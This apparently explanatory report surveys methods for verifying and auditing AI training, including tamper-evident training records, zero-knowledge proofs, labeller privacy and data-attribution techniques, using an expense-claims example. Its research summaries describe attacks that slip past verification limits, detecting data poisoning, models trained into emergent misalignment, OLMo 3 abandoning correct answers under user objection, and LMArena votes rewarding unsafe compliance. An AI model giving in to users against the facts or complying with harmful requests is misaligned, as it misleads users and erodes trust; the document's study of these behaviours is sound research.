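*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for organisations that pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. The provider trains the model, saves evidence at intervals and records hashes of it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Once the hashes are recorded, a random draw determines which intervals a committee will replay. The committee compares gradients instead of parameters, because some of the steps that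 turn gradients into parameter changes can shrink the traces of tampering. It accepts differences up to a limit based on earlier honest runs on various GPUs.

Su and colleagues tested OVIG against five kinds of cheating, including skipping part of the data, tampering with the data, and an attack designed to change chosen answers while staying within the limit. All five failed against OVIG, but the attack on chosen answers got past Proof-of-Learning and two other earlier methods in at least one setting each. With fixed training settings, OVIG wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. In a test on a Qwen3 language model, it added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the computation needed to work out the limit. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage and transmission by a factor of 1,996.

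OVIG relies on most committee members being honest, and it can detect only changes that show up in the gradients. It also offers no privacy for data that the committee opens in a dispute, so the expenses firm would have to let the committee read some of its employees' claims.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that checks training while it is running. After every update, the program records fingerprints of the data, the parameters and the optimiser's internal state. Each record depends on the one before, so changing or removing one breaks the chain. The program also recalculates a random sample of updates, 1% in the main experiments, to see whether it gets the same results.

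Recording all the parameters after every update would be too slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of directions to get a smaller table, and hashes that. As a simplified example, suppose the program condensed two weights into their sum. Changing one weight would change the sum, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not. In a real model, a trainer would have to alter many weights at once to keep the smaller table and its hash unchanged, which makes the change easier to catch by replay.

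Replaying 1% of updates works best against repeated cheating. If a firm changed one label in one update, that update would escape replay 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 false updates would all escape is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the program was nearly certain to detect secret changes to the training data on the scale that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model.

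The measured overhead is low, at most 19% more time and 11% more memory when training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes and put an upper limit on the chance that a false one does. However, the proof assumes a secure program that signs the records. In the practical version, this program runs on the trainer's own computer with its code deliberately scrambled. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify it, although a dishonest trainer would have a strong incentive to try.

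A checker can use the finished certificate to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. For the expenses firm, this could confirm that L-07's forty labels were used to train the model. Finding out whether they caused the refusal would require attribution or retraining. The experiments covered pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, but Liu and Sharma expect the method to work for any self-contained rule for updating parameters.

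### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement could be that a certain training procedure, applied to data with a certain Merkle root, produced a model with a certain hash. The data and the model can stay private, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure can't, because the checker needs it to verify the proof.

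*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every training step and combine the proofs into one certificate. Other systems prove only that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. This doesn't take more computation when training is longer, but the score alone doesn't show which labels the developer used.

Proving every step takes a lot of computation, so researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which freeze the large model and train a small add-on. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) both measure the resources such proofs require. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives figures for proofs about a short text used as a challenge.

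| Work | What the researchers timed | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | Calculating predictions, gradients and new parameters, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA training step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A 512-token challenge, for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | 15.7 to 130.6 seconds |

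The zkLLMPoT times leave out a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which would take roughly half an hour for 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one, taking under half a second for zkLLMPoT and under 0.2 seconds for Akgül and colleagues' final certificate. But proving 10,000 training steps one after another at Akgül and colleagues' speeds would take two to four days. Their method also needs simplified arithmetic, which made the models 2–3% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text. Their results deserve some caution because a good part of the paper's review of earlier work covers unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

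In reinforcement learning from human feedback, updates depend on rollouts and scores, so a developer would also have to prove that the language model generated the rollouts and that the reward model produced the scores. Researchers have built separate systems for proving that a given model produced a given output, but combining them with proofs of training would require more computation.

Proving that the labels came from people is a different problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that, under a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method can verify all computations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or a physical experiment. Such a method is possible if the source cryptographically signs every answer. At the expenses firm, L-07 would sign each label with a private digital key. The signature would prove that someone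 with the key had approved the label, but not that the judgement was careful.

### Project Lily and the people in the record

Investigators want to see each item exactly as the labeller saw it, but the item may contain someone else's private information. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Before rating answers, a contractor reads what the user wrote and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier activity, which can include where the person lives. In some of the material Cox saw, users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

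OpenAI told Cox that the conversations first pass through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal details. Contractors also have instructions to report any personal information they see. OpenAI says the public version of the filter detects about 98% of personal details on a standard test, but warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool". If the filter did equally well on real conversations, about 20,000 of every million personal details would still reach the contractors.

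Masking can also make the record harder to interpret. The filter masks private dates and account numbers as well as names, and it sometimes removes too much. If it hid a date that a labeller needed, a sensible label could later look like a mistake. The training record should therefore contain the masked version that the labeller saw, even if the developer keeps the original elsewhere.

OpenAI's help page on consumer data says that authorised staff and outside service providers may read users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. The page also says that the company logs all such access. Users may still not expect other people to read their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. Anthropic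 confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers, and Smith (2025), in *Fortune*, relays accounts from contractors who saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbots.

### Pseudonyms, storage and deletion

Labellers have privacy interests too. A code such as L-07 lets an auditor compare all of one person's labels without learning who they are, and the firm can store the list of names separately. This gives little protection in a small team. If three people label claims and two were on holiday on 3 March, anyone who knows this can identify L-07 from a label dated that day. Storing only the month would help, but the auditor could no longer see whether someone's standards changed during a long session.

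A million labels at one kilobyte each take up only one gigabyte, but saved models need far more space. A model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes, so 100 copies need 2.6 terabytes even without the optimiser's internal state. Saving fewer copies takes less space, but a checker then has to repeat more training steps to get from one copy to the next. With LoRA, the developer can save the large model once and then store only the small add-on at each stage.

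OpenAI promises on its help page to delete a chat within 30 days of the user clearing it, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the user's account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A chat may therefore stay in a training record after the user has deleted the original. Separating the chat from the account protects the user's identity but makes the chat harder to find if the user later wants it removed.

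Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve potentially relevant output, including temporary chats (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). OpenAI later wrote that it would keep a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

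If the expenses firm has to erase an entry, it can delete the contents and the random number but leave the hash in the Merkle tree. The auditor can still check the other entries. But nobody can replay an update that used the erased entry, and the model keeps whatever it learned from that entry.

The firm could avoid most of these problems by keeping only hashes. A million hashes take up 32 megabytes, and they reveal almost nothing if the firm mixes a random number into each entry before hashing it. If L-07 had kept a copy of an entry and its random number, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that the copy was genuine. Without such copies, the auditor couldn't read the instructions, find the strict labeller or retrain the model without the forty labels.

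## Tracing one decision back to the labels behind it

Retraining a model without certain labels is the most direct way to find out whether they caused a decision. This leave-out retraining takes seconds for a small model, but it can be so expensive for a large one that researchers estimate the result instead. The quality of their estimates varies widely.

### Leaving labels out

Suppose the expenses firm uses a simpler model than before. For each kind of claim, the model calculates the share of marks in which a labeller judged approval right, and the system approves the claim if that share is 0.5 or more. Claims under 500 with no receipt have four marks. Labeller A marked approval as right once, B marked it as wrong twice, and C marked it as wrong once.

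| Marks left out | Marks remaining | Share of "right" marks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 right, 3 wrong | 0.25 | Refuse |
| A's | 3 wrong | 0 | Refuse |
| C's | 1 right, 2 wrong | 0.33 | Refuse |
| One of B's | 1 right, 2 wrong | 0.33 | Refuse |
| Both of B's | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0.50 | Approve |

The refusal depends on B, the only labeller whose absence changes the decision. An auditor who left out one mark at a time would have missed this, because removing any single mark does not change the result.

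Grouping the marks differently can lead to a different conclusion. Leaving out C's mark and one of B's also brings the share to 0.50. If those two marks came after the firm issued stricter instructions, the refusal depends on the instructions as much as on B.

The test doesn't show that B was mistaken, since B may have been the only labeller who had read the policy. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone corrected a mark instead of leaving it out. Changing one of B's marks from "wrong" to "right" would make two of the four "right", and the system would approve the claim, although leaving out that mark alone would not have led to approval.

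Leave-out retraining can also miss a cause that many people share. Suppose ten labellers had each marked approval as wrong twice, and A was still the only one to mark it as right. The share of labels marking approval as right would be 1 in 21. Leaving out any one of the ten would raise it only to 1 in 19, and the system would still refuse the claim. None of the ten would appear responsible, even though their labels together caused the refusal.

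With large models, a different random seed can also change a decision. The auditor therefore needs several runs with the labels and several without, and should also try leaving out random sets of the same size. This is practical if the auditor already suspects B. Otherwise, testing 10,000 labels one at a time, at an hour per run, would take about 14 months. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method takes too much computation to be practical for language models, and that even approximate versions need hundreds of training runs.

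### Estimating the effect without retraining

The alternative that needs the least computation is to look for similar past examples. A program can compare the words in two texts, or compare their representations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes from them. For the employee's claim for 620 with a receipt, it would find other large claims with receipts and show how people had labelled them. But an example can influence a decision without closely resembling the case. If the model had learned from claims without receipts to count large amounts against a claim, those examples might rank low in the results.

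Influence functions estimate what would happen if one label counted slightly more or less. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The formula is:

influence = −(gradient of the result) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on the label)

The last term describes how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that label. The Hessian describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse converts the last term into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the loss curves less. The first term describes how much that change would affect the result under investigation, such as the chance of approval. To estimate the effect of removing the label, the auditor multiplies the influence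 by −1/n, where n is the number of labels.

With only four marks, this can be checked by hand. The model's one parameter is the share of "right" marks, which is 0.25. If "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, this share minimises the average loss, where the loss is half the squared difference between the share and the mark. For a "wrong" mark, the loss gradient is 0.25. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the result is also 1 because the result is the share itself. The influence is therefore −0.25, so removing the mark should raise the share by 0.25/4, or 0.0625. Removing both of B's marks should raise it to 0.375, and the system would still refuse the claim. When the system was retrained without them, the share rose to 0.50 and the system approved the claim.

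The estimate is too low because the formula does not account for the weight that the remaining marks gain when B's are removed. With 400 marks in the same proportions, leaving out two "wrong" marks would raise the share by 0.00126, and the estimate would be 0.00125. Influence functions are therefore accurate for small changes to a large file, but less so when one labeller supplied most of the labels on a rare kind of claim, which may be the case that worries an auditor.

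The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. The Hessian is another obstacle because it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC and DataInf.

The sign of an influence score depends on what the auditor measures. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Other researchers measure the effect on the model's error, so a positive score can mean that the label made the prediction worse. Anyone who stores influence scores should also record which convention was used.

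TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, follows the training run instead of looking only at its end point. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give the formula as a sum over saved copies of the model:

score = sum of step size × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the test case)

The dot means the program multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. A positive total means training on the example also reduced the error on the test case.

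In the three-parameter expense model, the first label marked approval of a small claim without a receipt as wrong. The test case is a large claim without a receipt, which should be refused. The loss gradients for the bias, the missing-receipt weight and the large-amount weight are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the first label and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the test case. Their dot product is 0.50, so TracIn predicts that the first label lowered the loss on the test case by 0.50. The loss actually fell by 0.38. For a large claim with a receipt, TracIn predicts a fall of 0.25, and the actual fall was 0.22. TracIn ranks the two effects correctly but overstates both.

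TracIn works only if the developer kept the step sizes and copies of the model saved during training. It also does not account for later training, which may strengthen or undo the effect of an early label.

Sung Min Park and colleagues designed TRAK (2023) for larger models. It randomly compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products. It then corrects for directions that many examples share, so a label doesn't score highly just for pushing the model the same way as most others. The full method averages the scores over several compressions and saved models. TRAK assumes that the model's output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its parameters, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

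### Checking the estimates

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates of this kind with actual retraining. They left an example out of one update, replayed the rest of the run, and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and real effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The largest fault Deng and colleagues could correct was that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW. AdamW carries over part of earlier updates and adjusts the step for each parameter separately. When they allowed for this, the correlation for the language model GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the largest step size they tried. For a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest step size and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest.

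Errors grew with the step size and with the amount of training after a label was used, so estimates are least reliable for labels used early in a long run. The calculation, like a replay of the training, needs the order of the data and the step sizes from the training log.

Jiao and colleagues used a test other than retraining. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and checked which methods could find them. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, comparing representations scored 0.989 out of 1, while the best gradient method, LESS, scored 0.627. When they added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. WildGuard, which classifies text as harmful or not and doesn't estimate influence, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. An investigator who relied on the attribution scores could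 easily have blamed the examples that taught the model to refuse.

Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training data, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that a search for matching words would no longer find the evidence. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient method LESS placed 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for a comparison of representations and 31% for a word search. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method and the comparison of representations both placed about 63%.

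Some newer methods try to avoid these weaknesses by working with the model's internal representations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use gradients over the representations because they consider gradients over the parameters too noisy and computationally demanding. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the single test case with a direction inside the model that stands for a concept, which makes the scores less dependent on shared wording.

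Models trained on bad advice in one area often start giving harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The clearest success under supervised learning comes from a study of this effect, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to a varied set of test questions were harmful. They ranked the examples by estimated influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained. To allow for chance, they repeated each test with 12 combinations of starting values and data order.

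Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference. The ranking therefore gave real information about which examples caused the behaviour. But the most influential fifth contained 1,180 examples, and most of the harmful behaviour remained without them. Training on low-ranked examples alone also produced a misaligned model.

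Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. Scores from one model helped with another, but less than the second model's own. If the expenses firm switches models, its auditor should recalculate the scores, even if the labels are the same.

### Human labels and the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labels first train a reward model, so that is the natural place to start looking for their influence. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find biased labels there. They used 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In the other, they reversed 4.17% to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user.

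Min and colleagues trained a reward model on each set. They also prepared a small set of trusted comparisons, in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery. They estimated how much each training label increased the reward model's error on the trusted set, and treated the labels that increased it most as suspect.

Influence functions gave a random biased label a higher score than a random unaltered one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% of the time for flattery bias. Methods that looked for unusual examples, or for labels the model was unsure about, reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also caught more biased labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to judge the answers.

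Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original data, without reversing any labels, and had people recheck the 100 most suspicious comparisons and 100 random ones.

| Comparisons | Mislabelled | Correctly labelled | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The scores are a good way to choose which labels to recheck, but a poor reason to delete labels automatically, since 38 of the 100 most suspect labels were correct.

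The results depend heavily on the trusted set. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but when Min and colleagues drew them from a different data set, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. Whoever chooses the set also decides what counts as bias. A trusted set of concise answers will make labels that favour long answers look harmful, even where the longer answer was better.

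The calculation is practical for an 8-billion-parameter model. Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the model and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. Without the compression, DataInf took 28.8 hours.

Influence scores could also help train labellers. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 comparisons, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but their weights differed. The program used Alice's labels as the trusted set, found which of Bob's labels helped or harmed the reward model, and adjusted Bob's weights accordingly. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy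 rose by 2.2%.

Alice and Bob were simulated with formulas, and Bob's weights changed exactly as the program calculated. A real labeller would have to look at some of the examples, work out what was wrong with them and remember it. Two real people might also disagree about how correct an answer is, which could not happen in the simulation.

An auditor could use the same formula to explain a single score by replacing the trusted set with one comparison. For instance, the auditor could estimate which labels led the reward model to prefer a padded answer to a concise one. This would not explain why the finished chatbot wrote the padded answer, because reinforcement learning comes between the reward model and the finished chatbot.

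### From rollouts to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a rollout changes the policy, and the changed policy then produces different rollouts for the next round of training. To leave out a rollout properly, an auditor would have to let the policy trained without it generate all the later ones. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines leave-out retraining in this way and derives a method for estimating its result.

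The tests used two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training. The correlation between the method's estimates and the actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, better than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. However, a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to support a claim about any particular rollout.

Looking only at immediate effects can also mislead. In a spacecraft-landing game, Liu and colleagues found moves that seemed harmful in the round where they occurred but improved the policy over several rounds. An auditor who checked only the first update would have wrongly blamed those moves.

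Weak estimates can still be useful for training. Liu and colleagues removed the rollouts with the worst scores and needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to reach the same performance on six standard tasks. Shu and colleagues discarded rollouts that pushed a language model away from a set of good worked solutions, and the model's results on reasoning tests generally improved. Filtering only requires estimates that are right more often than not, but an auditor who blames a particular rollout needs the estimate for that rollout to be right.

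In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause, using a set of tests called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal set out to teach a small language model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Training began with a supervised warm-up on ten examples, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four answers to each prompt and the program compared their rewards. During the first 200 steps, about half of the answers could receive a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A program awarded the bonus, so this was autonomous learning, but scores from a reward model would enter training in the same way.

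Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus. In three runs with different random seeds, the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 (seven, three and six of the 20 prompts). Removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing. These results come from an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment in which the bonus was available throughout training.

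Nautiyal then asked whether gradient methods could find the bonus rollouts without retraining. As a control, one ranking used only the size of each gradient, with no information about the behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
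| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only (control) | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All three gradient methods did more than four times better than chance, but the control beat them in two of the three runs. In this kind of training, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update, and the bonus made rewards unequal. The steps that contained bonus rollouts therefore had large gradients, and any method sensitive to gradient size would pick them out. Among the steps where the model had learned something, every method was close to chance.

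Those rankings gave every rollout in a step the same score, so Nautiyal also calculated gradients for individual rollouts. By then the model produced "QZXBT" so often that an answer without it was unusual, and a simple measure of each answer's probability under the model did at least as well as the gradient methods. After Nautiyal corrected for this, gradient similarity identified the behaviour better than chance in two of three runs. When Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from one of those two models, the result fell to about chance.

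Measuring the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone was more consistent. It matched the behaviour in all three runs, provided that the comparison used places where the word occurred in answers. When the gradient is measured over a whole answer, the many other tokens obscure this signal. It is unclear whether the approach would work for a flattering tone, which has no single token to measure.

The experiment used one model of 1.5 billion parameters, three seeds and one artificial behaviour that began with a supervised warm-up. Even without the bonus rollouts, the model in the first run still produced the word for about 65% of the test prompts because of the warm-up. The training log stored hashes rather than text, so Nautiyal had to study newly generated answers instead of the original rollouts. Larger models or other training methods may behave differently. Even so, the experiment is a good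 reason to distrust any attribution result from a single run without a control for gradient size.

Paulo and colleagues succeeded at attribution under supervised learning, while Nautiyal mostly did not under reinforcement learning. The training method may not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different models, behaviours and measures of success. There appears to be no published experiment that teaches the same behaviour to the same model in both ways and compares how well an attribution method traces it. Nautiyal's leave-out results show that rollouts can have a traceable effect, but it was difficult to find those rollouts without retraining.

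### Probes and causes spread across the data

Probe-based attribution compares a model's internal activity before and after training, without using parameter gradients. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe the method in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They investigated OLMo 2, an open language model that had developed an unwanted behaviour during direct preference optimisation (DPO). It refused a harmful request made on its own, but often complied when the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

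The method has three steps:

1. Take prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. Feed both answers to the earlier model and average the difference in its internal activity. The result is the probe.
2. For each training pair, calculate the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected answer.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the same direction as the probe.

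In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model on several altered versions of the data. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, which suggests that many had been labelled the wrong way round. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst models cut the behaviour by 84%.

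Running the probe over the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model as judge. The two more expensive methods did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a small number of pairs. The probe ranks pairs by resemblance, so the evidence that the pairs mattered comes from the retraining.

The same method failed on a later model from the same family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The study used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to flat contradiction. The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% afterwards.

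No training pair showed the model giving in like this. Only 4% of the data were conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that the probe had ranked highest, but the retrained models gave in about as often as before. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, was enough to produce the full effect. As with the ten strict labellers, but on a much larger scale, removing any one part changes nothing because the model learns the same thing from the rest.

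The main cause was the pairs that OLMo 3's developers had made without human judges, by always preferring a large model's answer to a much smaller one's. These pairs made up about half of the data, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user's objection. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, so it passed on this tendency even though the answers looked neutral. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the rate was 35%. When they reversed its labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

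Blank and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Human labels might have a similar effect if most labellers shared a slight leaning, but they did not test this. In OLMo 3's case, an auditor looking for individual entries to blame would have found none, although the training record did list which model wrote each answer.

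## Explaining a pattern of behaviour from the whole set of labels

When a lesson is spread across thousands of examples, as it was with OLMo 3, an auditor can summarise the whole set and see what it rewards.

The expense-claims system has only four kinds of claim, so the auditor can simply calculate how often labellers marked approval as right for each. If the figure was 85% for small claims with receipts and 30% for large ones with receipts, the labels as a whole favoured refusing large claims. Chatbot answers can differ in thousands of ways, so the auditor first has to find out which differences to count.

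### Finding the features that labels reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes WIMHF, a method that automatically looks for these differences using comparisons between two answers, A and B.

A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts B's list from A's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across the data. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does.

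At this stage, a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it in words, a language model reads five pairs of answers for which the feature has high values and writes what distinguishes the two answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the second model's marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test.

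The labels come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

chance that A is preferred = logistic(constant + b × feature + c × difference in length)

People often prefer longer answers, so without the length term, a feature that makes answers longer would get credit for their length. Movva and colleagues use b to calculate how much the feature changes an answer's predicted win rate, which is how often labellers would choose it.

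Leaving the labels until last lets a developer check for gaps in the data before paying anyone to label it. For example, if both answers in every pair take the same view of religion, the labels can't show which view people prefer.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven data sets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit votes. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. These are some of the features they found:

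| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

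The strongest pattern in the votes on LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, was a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers with the highest values for refusal and found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer. Labellers for HH-RLHF tended to prefer refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

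To see whether the votes against refusals affected a model, the team trained a reward model on LMArena's data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and trained again. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, still under half, with no significant loss on other subjects. The experiment tested a reward model, not a chatbot trained with one. But because the team changed the labels and measured the effect, it is much better evidence of a cause than the regression alone.

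The regression shows only that a feature is correlated with being chosen. In the Community Alignment result, labellers tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability. The examples suggest that these answers brought it up where it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

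WIMHF's features also miss some of the information in the labels. They predict choices better than guessing, but their improvement over guessing is only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's. Averages can obscure minority preferences too. Community Alignment's labellers strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

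### Turning labels into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from judgements, the reverse of Constitutional AI. A language model reads each comparison and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and has a model apply each remaining rule to all the comparisons. It discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons, ranks the rest by how many choices they predict correctly minus how many they get wrong, and combines the best few into a constitution.

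If the constitution summarises the labels well, a model that follows it should be able to reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, using 648 comparisons that were each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the labels, which left little room for improvement, so the team also tried reversing them all. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution extracted from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on another 65 comparisons. The rules captured something about the data but left about a third of the labels unexplained.

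Findeis and colleagues warn that different constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that perhaps none of them reflects what the labellers had in mind. Some of the constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels included a rule to prefer verbose or redundant answers. Probably no labeller followed such a rule on purpose, but a developer would want to know that the data supported it.

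Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking each method's top ten features or principles on each of five data sets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. When they put both sets into one regression, 21 of the principles still added information, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

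### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how he and his colleagues had screened applications, then adjusted the program until its scores closely matched theirs. This resembles assisted training, except that Franglen made the adjustments by hand instead of using gradient descent. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in the *British Medical Journal*, reports a correlation of 90–95% with the selectors' gradings by 1979. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

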